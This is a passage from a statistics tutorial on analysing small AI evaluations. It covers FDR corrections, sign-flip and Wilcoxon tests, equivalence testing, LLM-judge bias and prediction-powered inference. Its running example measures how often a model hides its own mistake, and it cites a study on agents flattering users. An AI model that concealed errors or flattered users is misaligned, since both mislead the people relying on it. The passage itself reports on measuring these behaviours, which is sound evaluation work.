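Benjamini-Hochberg is conservative when most of the effects in a family are real. With independent tests, its actual FDR is at most 5% multiplied by the share of tests with no effect. If that share in the cheap-talk study were 20 out of 96, the FDR would be at most about 1%.

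The statistician John Storey introduced the q-value to make use of this. His method first estimates the share of tests with no effect, written $\pi_0$. When there is no effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them should exceed 0.5. Doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 and dividing by m therefore estimates $\pi_0$. In the simplest version, the q-value is the Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted value multiplied by that estimate.

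Adjusted p-values and q-values can lead to different conclusions. If $\pi_0$ were 0.5 in the six-test example, the adjusted value of 0.067 for hiding a mistake would become a q-value of 0.034. But six tests are far too few to estimate $\pi_0$. None of the six p-values exceeds 0.5, so the estimate is zero, and every q-value would be zero too, even for a p-value of 0.41. Storey's method suits fields such as genetics, where one study may test thousands of genes.

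Many AI papers nonetheless write q for an ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted p-value, as Lorè and colleagues do, so the name of the procedure is a better guide to how a value was calculated than the letter q.

### A pooled p-value in the family

These methods all assume that the p-values they receive are correct. Suppose the experimenter tests five of the behaviours properly but, for the sixth, hiding a mistake, enters the pooled p-value of 0.0056 instead of the correct 0.056. This is the second-smallest of the six p-values, so its Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted value is 0.0056 × 6/2, or 0.017, and it passes. It would also pass under Bonferroni (0.034) and even under Benjamini-Yekutieli (0.041).

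The error also affects the other results. The new small p-value near the top of the list moves each of the next three down one rank, which lowers their adjusted p-values. For the behaviour with a p-value of 0.032, the adjusted value falls from 0.048 to 0.038, though its own data have not changed.

Pseudoreplication can shrink a p-value by much more than any correction for a handful of tests would raise it, so a stricter correction doesn't reliably fix the problem. The experimenter has to choose the right unit of analysis before adjusting the p-values.

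### One test across scenarios, or one test in each

A researcher with eight scenarios can run one test of the average effect or a separate test on the trials within each scenario. Fisher's exact test suits the small counts in the running example. In scenario 3, the behaviour occurred in 19 of 40 trials, 5 under control and 14 under treatment. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if those 19 occurrences fell among the 40 trials at random, and here it is 0.010. For scenario 7, with counts of 1 and 9, it is 0.008, and in the other six scenarios it is above 0.3.

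The experimenter chose these two scenarios after looking at all eight, so the family contains eight tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted value for scenario 3 is 0.0104 × 8/2 = 0.042. Scenario 7 has the smallest p-value, and multiplying it by eight gives 0.067, but the procedure takes the lowest value at that rank or any later one, so its adjusted value is also 0.042. Neither scenario would pass under the Holm correction.

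The experimenter therefore has some evidence, though not very strong, that the added sentence changed the model's behaviour in scenarios 3 and 7, while the average effect across scenarios has a p-value of 0.056. These results are compatible because the separate tests concern two particular scenarios and the t-test concerns scenarios of this kind in general. The average is uncertain because an effect confined to a few scenarios makes the differences vary widely, and a new set of eight might contain four scenarios like scenario 3 or none.

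The average effect can also be significant when no single scenario comes close to significance. Suppose the sentence raised the true rate from 30% to 45% in every scenario. A typical scenario would go from 6 occurrences in 20 trials to 9, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.51. But the eight differences would vary only through trial noise, so a t-test on them would typically give a p-value of about 0.03.

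Scenarios picked for their large changes tend to overstate the effect, so the 45-point rise in scenario 3 would probably shrink in a fresh set of trials. A significant change in scenario 3 and a nonsignificant one in scenario 4 also don't prove that the two effects differ. Showing that would require testing the difference directly. The cheap-talk study has stronger evidence of variation, because messages significantly reduced switching in most combinations and significantly increased it in five, all in the friendship or teamwork setting.

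The study's 96 tests are separate, each covering one model in one game and setting, so they don't establish how a model would behave in other games. For Falcon, messages reduced switching by 16.8, 12.2, 0.5 and 3.8 points in the four games. The average reduction of 8.3 points is clearly above zero for these four games, but a t-test on the four reductions, which treats the games as a sample from a larger set, gives a p-value of about 0.11.

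### Who chooses the family, and when

The choice of family can matter as much as the choice of correction. If the experimenter with six p-values had also measured two behaviours that the added sentence didn't affect, only two of the eight results would pass, instead of four of the six. A researcher can also make the correction more lenient by adding tests that are certain to be significant. A p-value of 0.04 has an adjusted value of 0.08 when the only other test in the family is clearly nonsignificant. Adding eight tests with tiny p-values lowers the adjusted value to 0.044.

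A similar effect occurs unintentionally in the cheap-talk study. The 48 strong results for Qwen and Granite helped set the cut-off of 0.040 that also applied to Gemma and Falcon. If Gemma and Falcon had formed their own family, the cut-off would have been at most 0.029, and some of their weaker results might not have passed. Either grouping is valid, with a single family suited to a claim about all 96 combinations and a separate family for each model suited to claims about individual models.

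In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) matched 412 human authors with text from three language models. They tested whether 20 features of the writing, such as sentiment and readability, fluctuated more from year to year in the human text than in the matched model text. They corrected the 20 tests for each model as a separate family instead of treating all 60 as one. With separate families, each family in which no effect is real still has up to a 5% chance of at least one false positive, so a report with many such families will probably contain a few false positives.

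A researcher who chooses the family of tests after seeing the p-values can pick the one that gives the answer they want. At four of the 14 layers in Qwen, removing the component didn't change the switching rate of any run. Leaving out those four tests would lower the adjusted p-value for layer 28 from 0.07 to about 0.05, but nobody could have known to leave them out before seeing the results.

Lin therefore advises researchers to define the family in advance and to sort their tests into three groups. For a few planned comparisons that test the main claim, Lin recommends Holm's method, though a single planned test needs no correction. FDR control suits an exploratory set with a definite number of tests, where a few false positives are acceptable because later work can check them. If the exploration is open-ended, the number of tests is unknown, so Lin recommends reporting estimates and confidence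 intervals without claiming significance. Researchers should also disclose everything they tried, including prompts they abandoned during development.

*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026), a study that puts chatbots in the role of therapy clients, follows the same division in its analysis plan. The session is the unit of analysis. The plan corrects the seven primary comparisons as one family with Holm's method, and the additional analyses with Benjamini-Hochberg within each experiment. Four of the seven primary results remained significant after correction. The weakest of these had a p-value of 0.0021, which Holm's method multiplies by four to give 0.0084. The next p-value was 0.18, so with effects this clear, the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method would have kept the same four results.

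When a p-value is closer to the threshold, the family of tests it is corrected with can decide whether it passes. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested ways of filtering and arranging what an AI agent remembers about its user, partly to stop the agent from flattering the user. With the model Kimi-K2.6, the rate of these failures fell from 43.4% to 32.0% under one arrangement and to 32.8% under another. The two arrangements differed by one case in 122. The first result had a p-value of 0.0094 and ranked fourth in an exploratory family of eight tests, which gave an adjusted value of 0.019. The second had a p-value of 0.019 and ranked third in a family of eight that Liu and Ding had fixed in advance, which gave an adjusted value of 0.051. If one more test in that family had produced a p-value below 0.019, the second result would have ranked fourth and passed with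 an adjusted value of 0.038.

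## Simulated evaluations with few scenarios, and which tests keep their stated error rate

Statisticians use simulations to check whether a method, such as a t-test on eight or twenty scenarios, gives sound p-values to put into a correction, because the true effect in real data is unknown. They choose the true effect, generate thousands of data sets from it, and apply the method to each. When the true effect is zero, the share of data sets with a p-value below 0.05 is the false positive rate, which should be 5%. The share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true value is the coverage, which should be 95%.

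These shares are estimates too. Over 300 repetitions, a false positive rate of 5% has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/300), or 1.3 percentage points. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017), a guide for statisticians, stresses the importance of reporting this error.

### Normal approximations with few yes-or-no answers

The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). By this theorem, the average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that language model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions are often too small for this approximation to be reliable.

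The simulation drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each, it generated 200 data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with one right-or-wrong answer per question. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, an exact calculation gives coverage of about 77% with 10 questions and 50% with 3.

The intervals do worst when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. In scenario 2 of the running example, the model hid its mistake in none of 20 control trials. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which implies that the model never hides its mistake. But a model that hides its mistake in 5% of trials would have a 36% chance of hiding it in none of 20. The Wilson score interval avoids this problem by including every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed count.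 For 0 out of 20, it runs from 0% to 16%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones, which start from an assumed distribution of true rates and update it with the data. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size, unlike the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends. However, the main simulations favour the Bayesian methods because the true rates are drawn from the distribution those methods assume. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the normal approximation.

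### What the t-test corrects

With few scenarios, the normal approximation has two weaknesses. It treats the estimated standard deviation as exact, and it assumes that the average follows a bell curve. The t-test accounts for the uncertainty in the standard deviation, but it still assumes a bell curve.

For eight differences that follow a bell curve, a multiplier of 1.96 gives a false positive rate of 9%, while the t-test's multiplier of 2.36 gives exactly 5%. With 100 such differences, the 1.96 multiplier gives 5.3%. So the poor coverage that Bowyer and colleagues found with 100 questions comes mainly from the yes-or-no data, and switching to a t-interval would barely improve it.

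Bowyer and colleagues consider t-intervals only in an appendix, for unpaired comparisons of two models on yes-or-no answers. Coverage was better, but with few questions the intervals were more than 1 wide. They call such intervals useless because an interval from 0 to 1 would always contain the answer. That is true of a single rate, but a difference between two rates can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so only an interval 2 wide is certain to contain it. The appendix doesn't cover paired differences between scenario averages, which the t-test in the running example uses.

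### Tests that don't assume a bell curve

If the added sentence had no effect, swapping the control and treatment labels within a scenario would not matter on average, so each scenario's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The sign-flip permutation test compares the observed total of these differences with the totals from every possible combination of signs. The software package *evalci* (2026) lists every combination for up to 12 items.

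The eight differences in the running example are +5, 0, +45, +10, +5, −5, +40 and +20 points, which add up to 120. Without the zero, the remaining seven can take 2⁷ = 128 combinations of signs. Their sizes add up to 130, so the total reaches 120 only if all seven are positive or if one of the three 5-point differences is negative. That gives four combinations, and reversing all their signs gives four more with totals of −120 or lower. The two-sided p-value is therefore 8/128, or 0.0625, close to the t-test's 0.056.

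The sign test counts the directions of the differences and ignores their sizes. Six of the seven differences are positive. Seven flips of a fair coin split 6 to 1 or more unevenly in 16 of 128 possible outcomes, so p is 0.125. The p-value is higher because the test gives the 45-point rise no more weight than a 5-point one.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the sizes of the differences with ranks. The three 5-point differences share a rank of 2, and the others rank from 4 to 7. The negative ranks add up to 2, and counting the combinations at least this extreme gives a p-value of 0.0625 again. But many programs switch to a normal approximation when there are ties or zeros, which gives 0.041, or 0.050 with the common continuity correction. An experimenter could get a significant result just by changing a software setting, so the version of the test needs to be chosen in advance.

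McNemar's test is for experiments with one yes-or-no result per scenario in each condition. Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided form of it to check compressed models. Suppose that in an experiment with 60 scenarios, the behaviour appears only under treatment in nine and only under control in two. The exact two-sided test ignores the other 49 scenarios. Its p-value is the probability that 11 tosses of a fair coin would split 9 to 2 or more unevenly, which is 0.065. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.039. The test doesn't suit the 160 trials per condition in the running example, because individual control trials aren't paired with individual treatment trials.

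The bootstrap, which the cheap-talk study used, gives a 95% interval from about 4 to 28 points for the average of the eight differences. This excludes zero, while the t-interval, from −0.5 to 30.5, includes it. The bootstrap interval is narrower because resampling slightly understates the spread and ignores the uncertainty in estimating that spread from only eight values. Both problems matter much less with 100 pairs of agents in each condition, as in the cheap-talk study.

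### The smallest possible p-value

With S scenarios, the smallest two-sided p-value from a sign-flip test is 2/2^S, because only two of the 2^S combinations have every sign the same. For five scenarios this is 2/32, or 0.0625, so no result can reach the 0.05 threshold, even if the rate rises from 0% to 100% in every scenario. The same limit applies to exact Wilcoxon and sign tests. Six scenarios lower the minimum to 0.031. Eight lower it to 0.008, which is still too high to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven tests.

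A t-test has no such limit. Five differences of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 points give a p-value of 0.0006. The p-value can be this low only because the test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which five values can't confirm.

*The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of machine translation, compared prompts with Wilcoxon tests on 12 pairs of scores. Two kinds of prompt beat the basic one in all 12 pairs, by averages of 0.81 and 0.48 points. Both comparisons have a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest that 12 pairs allow, so the p-values don't reflect that one improvement was larger. The pairs also came from only four articles, each with prompts in three languages. If the article is the unit of analysis, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125.

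### The evalstats simulations

Arawjo ran a much broader set of simulations in September 2026 to choose the default methods for evalstats, a Python package for analysing small AI evaluations. The simulated scores were yes-or-no, continuous between 0 and 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. Some of the continuous data sets were deliberately awkward, such as one in which 70% of scores were exactly 0. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results.

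| Coverage of 95% intervals | One yes-or-no rate (15 items, 100 items) | Average of continuous scores (15, 100) | Paired difference in continuous scores (15, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69%, 91% | not reported | not reported |
| t-interval | 72%, 91% | 88%, 94% | 95%, 95% |
| Bootstrap | 69%, 91% | 86%, 94% | 92%, 95% |
| Arawjo's recommendation | 96%, 95% (Wilson) | 95%, 95% (logit-t) | 95%, 95% (logit-t) |

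The logit-t interval is a t-interval on transformed scores, which keeps it from extending below 0 or above 1.

The t-interval does poorly for single averages because some of the simulated scores pile up at 0 or 1. If most scenarios score 0 and a few score high, a small sample can easily miss the high ones. The sample average and standard deviation are then both too small, so the interval is too low and too narrow. Comparing two conditions on the same scenarios largely avoids this problem. When the treatment has no effect, a chance high score is equally likely in either condition, so the differences are symmetric around zero.

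Scores at 0% or 100% can still distort a paired t-test. If only one of eight scenarios changes and the rest stay at 0%, t is exactly 1 and p is 0.35, whether that scenario rises by 10 points or by 100, because the mean difference and its standard error increase in the same proportion. If four scenarios rise by the same amount and four don't change, the t-test gives p = 0.033, but the sign-flip test gives p = 0.125. If every difference is the same, the standard deviation is zero and t is undefined.

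Over many simulated experiments with no true effect, the paired t-test was nevertheless reliable.

| False positive rate (should be 5%) | Continuous, 20 items | Continuous, 100 items | Yes-or-no, 20 items | Yes-or-no, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 4.9% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Wilcoxon | 4.8% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Sign-flip permutation | 5.0% | 5.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Sign test | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
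| McNemar, exact | not applicable | not applicable | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| McNemar, mid-p | not applicable | not applicable | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Bootstrap | 7.0% | 5.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

The sign-flip test, the sign test and McNemar's exact test reject at the same rates for yes-or-no results because they are equivalent for such data. Every nonzero difference is +1 or −1, so all three tests compare the number of +1s with the number of heads expected from tossing a fair coin once per nonzero difference.

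Arawjo also reports the highest false positive rate in any simulated setting, which for continuous scores was 9.7% for the t-test and 13.3% for the bootstrap. Each setting was repeated only 300 times, so across hundreds of settings, a test with a true rate of 5% would reach about 9% in at least one by chance. The t-test's highest rate is therefore not a concern, but the bootstrap's is too high to be due to chance alone.

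These rates apply only when the treatment has no effect in any scenario, which is a stricter condition than an average effect of zero. Suppose a sentence raises the rate of a behaviour by 5 points in nine out of ten scenarios and lowers it by 45 points in the tenth, so that the average effect is zero. A random set of eight scenarios will contain none of the exceptions 43% of the time. All eight differences will then be about +5 points, and the sign-flip test will give a p-value of 0.008. This result correctly shows that the sentence changes behaviour, but concluding that it raises the average rate would be wrong. The t-test and the Wilcoxon test fail in the same way. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the permutation test assumes differences are symmetric around the value being tested.

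### Recommendations, and where the two papers disagree

For numeric scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test because it is slightly more cautious with few items, doesn't assume a normal distribution and is widely known. The t-test did about as well, detecting 54.2% of simulated effects in continuous scores compared with 53.7% for Wilcoxon. It also better suits a report about average effects, because its p-value and confidence interval both concern the mean. Another package, *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), recommends the t-test only for more than 30 items with roughly normal scores. Arawjo's results suggest this limit is stricter than necessary for paired differences.

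For yes-or-no results, Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p test, although the Wilcoxon test detected slightly more real effects. The mid-p test was less likely to contradict the confidence interval that evalstats prints beside its result.

Bowyer et al. and Arawjo agree that normal approximations and ordinary bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples, and that Wilson intervals work well for a single rate. They disagree about the interval for a paired difference in yes-or-no results. Bowyer et al. recommend their Bayesian method, while Arawjo prefers an older formula by Bonett and Price. In Arawjo's simulations, the lowest coverage in any setting was 91.7% for Bonett-Price and 89.0% for the Bayesian method. With 300 repetitions per setting, this gap is weak evidence that Bonett-Price has better coverage. The Bayesian method detected more of the real effects, 24% compared with 20%.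 Arawjo found that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, which doesn't conflict with the results of Bowyer et al., who tested it only up to 100.

The package evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the running example. Arawjo says the simulations only loosely informed this cutoff. At around 15 items, it is hardest to control false positives without losing the ability to detect real effects. The published breakdown of false positive rates by size starts at 20 items, so it doesn't show whether a t-test on eight scenarios is reliable. The simulations also used one score per item, and Arawjo leaves validating methods for repeated runs to later work. However, averages over 20 trials should behave much like the continuous scores.

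### Power, and what a nonsignificant result means

A test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, depends on the size of that effect. With eight scenarios and a standard deviation of 18.5 points, a t-test has about a 50% chance of detecting a true average effect of 15 points. The chance falls to about 26% for an effect of 10 points and to 10% for 5 points. The true effect would have to be about 21 points for the power to reach the customary 80%.

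A nonsignificant result from eight scenarios is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect, since the experiment would usually miss a moderate one. The running example's p-value of 0.056 does not show that the sentence made no difference, and the best estimate is still a rise of 15 points. Even if p were 0.5, the interval would run from about −11 to 20 points. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, researchers in the life sciences routinely misread nonsignificant results as showing no effect despite decades of warnings, perhaps because they often need to show that an effect is negligible.

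### Equivalence testing

To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher can use an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common version, known as TOST (two one-sided tests). The researcher first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the smallest effect that would matter, and then tries to reject both the claim that the true effect is $-\Delta$ or lower and the claim that it is $+\Delta$ or higher. For paired differences, the two statistics are

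$$t_{\text{lower}} = \frac{\bar{d} + \Delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\bar{d} - \Delta}{\text{SE}}$$

The effect counts as negligible if both one-sided tests are significant at the 0.05 level, meaning $t_{\text{lower}}$ is high enough and $t_{\text{upper}}$ is low enough. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

The unit of analysis matters here too. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used TOST to compare two methods of reading information from a model's internal activity. It averaged the repeated runs for each of ten models and ran the t-tests on the ten averages.

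The margin should reflect what matters in practice, and researchers should set it before seeing the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared eight similarly scoring models on 62 questions with a margin of 5 percentage points, far below the gaps of 30 to 48 points between these models and another group. It also checked margins of 3 and 7 points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) committed in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as proof of equivalence.

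Equivalence tests need a lot of data. In the running example, the 90% interval runs from 2.6 to 27.4 points, so the data can't rule out a large effect. Even if the average difference had been zero with the same spread, the interval would have extended 12.4 points either way, too far to show that the effect is smaller than 10 points. If the sentence truly had no average effect, about 31 scenarios would give an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 10 points, and about 120 would give the same chance for a margin of 5 points.

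## A multi-agent experiment whose effect came from the model that scored it

A t-test on the right unit of analysis still assumes that the scores are correct. In many AI experiments the scores come from an LLM judge, a language model that reads each output and decides whether the behaviour occurred. If the judge makes more mistakes in one condition than in the other, the extra mistakes look like an effect of the treatment.

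Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, re-scored an experiment whose effect had come from the model that scored it. The experiment tested whether AI agents spread errors when they share their work. Three agents planned a trip together: a planner, a booking agent, and an advisor on weather and dining. All three ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each trial, the team worked through one of eight scenarios, each with its own destination, dates and budget. Rodrigues planted an error in each agent's information. For example, the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city and airport.

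The experiment compared a condition in which the agents exchanged nothing with one in which each agent received everything the other two wrote and pairs of agents also compared summaries. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, read eight outputs per trial and listed which of six facts about the trip each one contradicted. The trial's score was the share of facts contradicted, averaged over the outputs.

The score was 0.289 without sharing and 0.554 with it, a difference of 0.265. With the trial as the unit of analysis, p was about 10⁻⁸ and Cohen's d was 5.95. Rodrigues first concluded that sharing had contaminated the teams by spreading one agent's wrong city to the others.

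### Reporting an error and making one

The judge had instructions to flag any statement incompatible with a fact, so it would flag a planner for pointing out that the booking agent had the wrong city, even though the planner had caught the error. Agents can only report a teammate's error if they see it, so sharing raises the score even when nobody adopts the error.

For the re-scoring, three models from different companies labelled how each of 1,832 saved outputs handled each fact. The four labels were for outputs that gave the correct value, asserted a wrong value as their own, only attributed a wrong value to another source, or didn't address the fact. A label counted if at least two judges chose it.

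| Score | No sharing (25 trials) | Full sharing (10 trials) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 (0.225 to 0.305) |
| New judges, any wrong value | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 (0.152 to 0.247) |
| Attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 (0.153 to 0.288) |
| Asserted as the agent's own | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 (−0.046 to 0.004) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Most of the original increase remained when the new judges counted every wrong value, but it disappeared when they counted only the agents' own assertions. The planner and advisor wrote 50 of the outputs in the sharing condition. By majority label, they asserted the wrong city in none of these and attributed it to someone else in 49.

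The size of the increase also fits this explanation. The planner and advisor wrote five of the eight scored outputs, and the wrong city affected two of the six facts, the destination and the airport. If the planner and advisor reported both wrong values every time, the score would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208. Their reports of these two facts added 0.204.

### Checks by trial and by scenario

The intervals in the table treat trials as independent, but trials in the same scenario had similar scores. Among the trials without sharing, the ICC by scenario was 0.39. The ten sharing trials also covered only six of the eight scenarios, so some of the difference could have come from the mix of scenarios. Rodrigues therefore compared the conditions within scenarios and found a difference of −0.010 (−0.036 to 0.016) in asserted errors. A permutation test that shuffled the condition labels within each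 scenario gave a p-value of 0.39. Six scenarios are few for estimating such an interval, but its upper end is far below +0.265.

A score that never changes would also show no effect, so Rodrigues checked the score by comparing teams with and without planted errors. The asserted score was 0.120 higher with the errors, but 97% of that increase came from the booking agent, whose instructions told it to state the wrong values. The check therefore doesn't show that the judges would detect a planner quietly adopting the wrong city.

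Later runs gave mixed results. In 40 new trials per condition, with two Claude models as judges, sharing lowered the asserted score by 0.051 when an error counted only if both judges found it, but raised it by 0.016 (0.002 to 0.030) when one judge was enough. When the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, 2 of 40 planner and advisor outputs did assert the wrong city. The evidence strongly suggests that the original effect was mostly a scoring error, but it doesn't settle whether sharing has a small effect in either direction.

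### How unequal errors create an effect

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the arithmetic. Suppose a behaviour truly occurs at rate p in one condition. The judge wrongly flags a share α of the trials without the behaviour and misses a share β of the trials with it. The rate it reports is then too high by

$$b = \alpha(1-p) - \beta p$$

and the reported difference between conditions is wrong by $b_{\text{treatment}} - b_{\text{control}}$.

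Suppose an LLM judge had scored the running example, and the true rate of hiding a mistake was 30% in both conditions. If the judge made no errors under control but wrongly flagged 21% of the treatment trials in which the model hid nothing, its scores would give rates of 30% under control and about 45% under treatment. The whole 15-point increase would come from the judge's errors. This could happen if the added sentence led the model to discuss its mistakes at greater length, and the judge misclassified some of that discussion as evasion.

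More trials would bring the reported difference closer to 15 points, not to zero. More scenarios would shrink the standard error around the same wrong number, so the p-value would fall. A false discovery rate correction wouldn't help either, because it assumes that each p-value is valid. In the sharing experiment, multiplying the original p-value by 15, the number of comparisons in the analysis, would still leave it below one in a million.

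A judge distorts the result less when its error rates are the same in both conditions. If it catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, a true difference of 15 points is measured as 15 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 12 points. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) treats this as the benign case because the judge only rescales the effect.

Other comparisons have also found unequal scoring errors. Crayton asked models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then varied the follow-up prompt. An automatic scorer, which combined fixed rules with an LLM judge, agreed with a reference rater on 92% of answers, but its false positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% across six prompts. Each rate was based on only 20 to 38 answers, and the variation wasn't significant. The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases, where one prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according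 to the scorer and 2.3 according to the reference rater, a difference of 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). The reference rater was also a language model, so this is better evidence that the two automated scorers disagreed than of which one was right.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) had a firmer reference for checking judges of coding agents, because software tests show whether the agents' code works. Three judges each compared 20 pairs of agent versions, and in 32 of the 60 comparisons Li detected errors that differed between the two versions. In a separate test of customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap by penalising a habit that did not affect the official score.

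### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers usually defend a judge by reporting how well it agrees with people. For yes-or-no labels, a common measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

If a judge and a person agree on 90% of answers and chance alone would give 50% agreement, kappa is 0.8. For rating scales, a weighted version penalises disagreements by the square of their size. By a widely used convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher values are "almost perfect".

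Arawjo simulated judges that favoured one condition when people would have seen no difference. For ratings from 1 to 5, the false positive rate peaked when the judge's agreement with people was 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures, and it returned to 5% only above 0.99. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa lowered the false positive rate, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time.

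The false positive rate peaks at high agreement because random errors, which lower agreement, also hide a judge's bias. Suppose people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.14, and a judge adds 0.3 points to every rating in one condition. If its other errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.5, weighted kappa is about 0.90, and a t-test with 200 independent answers per condition finds a false difference about two thirds of the time. If the random errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, kappa drops to about 0.53 and the false positive rate to about 36%. In Arawjo's simulations, the rate stayed at 5% when the judge had no bias towards either condition. So high agreement doesn't cause false positives, but it can't rule out a bias large enough to produce them.

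Arawjo demonstrates the problem with 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Six models from six companies rated the essays, and their average was the judge's score. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judge's weighted kappa against trained raters was 0.66, or "substantial agreement". The judge's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), as did three of the six pairs of topics after correction. But the trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). On average, the models overrated essays on being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those on distance learning by 0.06, a shared bias that averaging their scores didn't remove.

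Arawjo chose these topics because the human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that a validated judge can produce a false finding but doesn't show how often this happens. A biased judge can also hide a real effect. In a second demonstration, which used synthetic data, a prompt made feedback shorter and better, but scores from a judge that rewarded length showed no improvement.

### Prediction-powered inference

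Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge's average. It has four steps:

1. The judge scores every answer.
2. People label a random subset of the answers.
3. The researcher calculates the average gap between judge and human scores in that subset.
4. The researcher subtracts the gap from the judge's average over all the answers.

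With n answers, of which people label m, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{judge}_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\text{judge}_j - \text{human}_j)$$

Suppose an experimenter runs 1,000 different scenarios in each condition, with one trial each, and people label 100 answers per condition.

| | Control | Treatment | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, all 1,000 answers | 30% | 45% | 15 |
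| Judge, the 100 labelled answers | 32% | 43% | 11 |
| People, the same 100 answers | 29% | 31% | 2 |
| Average gap (points) | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Corrected rate | 27% | 33% | 6 |

The corrected difference is 6 points instead of 15. Its standard error depends on how often the judge and the human labellers disagree. If the judge wrongly flagged 5 labelled answers under control and 14 under treatment, and missed 2 in each, the standard error is 4.8 points and the difference is not significant. Using the human labels alone would give a standard error of 6.5 points. Using the judge's scores alone would give 2.1 points, which is too small because it omits uncertainty about the judge's bias.

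PPI works even with a biased judge, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased for any number of labels. But the human-labelled subset must be a random sample from each condition. If people label only suspicious-looking answers, the gap won't represent the rest. Most versions also assume that researchers choose what to collect without looking at earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). A paired comparison needs human labels for the same scenarios in both conditions. Researchers also must not use the labelled answers to improve the judge, or the gap will look smaller than it is.

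Labels from an earlier model or prompt are a poor substitute for fresh ones. When Li corrected the judges' scores for new coding agents using error rates measured on the previous versions, the average error in the comparisons rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

The correction can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them, so Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 per condition and advises at least 30. The gain depends on the squared correlation ρ² between judge and human scores. The effective number of human labels is roughly

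$$\frac{m}{1 - \rho^2(1 - m/n)}$$

When 30 of 300 answers have human labels and ρ² is 0.4, the result is as precise as 47 human labels would be. Arawjo considers the judge not worth using below a ρ² of about 0.2. In the essay example, the corrected p-value was 0.31. Across 300 random selections of essays to label, the corrected analysis reported a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as an analysis of the human labels alone.

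For an experiment as small as the running example, people could label all 320 trials. With more trials per scenario, an experimenter could correct the two rates within each scenario and run the t-test on the eight corrected differences. The evalstats package doesn't yet combine PPI with repeated runs.

The human labels also have to measure the intended behaviour. If people had followed the original judge's instructions in the sharing experiment, they too would have flagged agents for reporting a teammate's error, and PPI would not have removed the false effect. Rodrigues has set aside 120 outputs for a person to label with the new scheme, including 30 from each of the two main conditions, but those labels are still pending.

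## The trolley problem with reworded prompts, and whether scenarios stand for others

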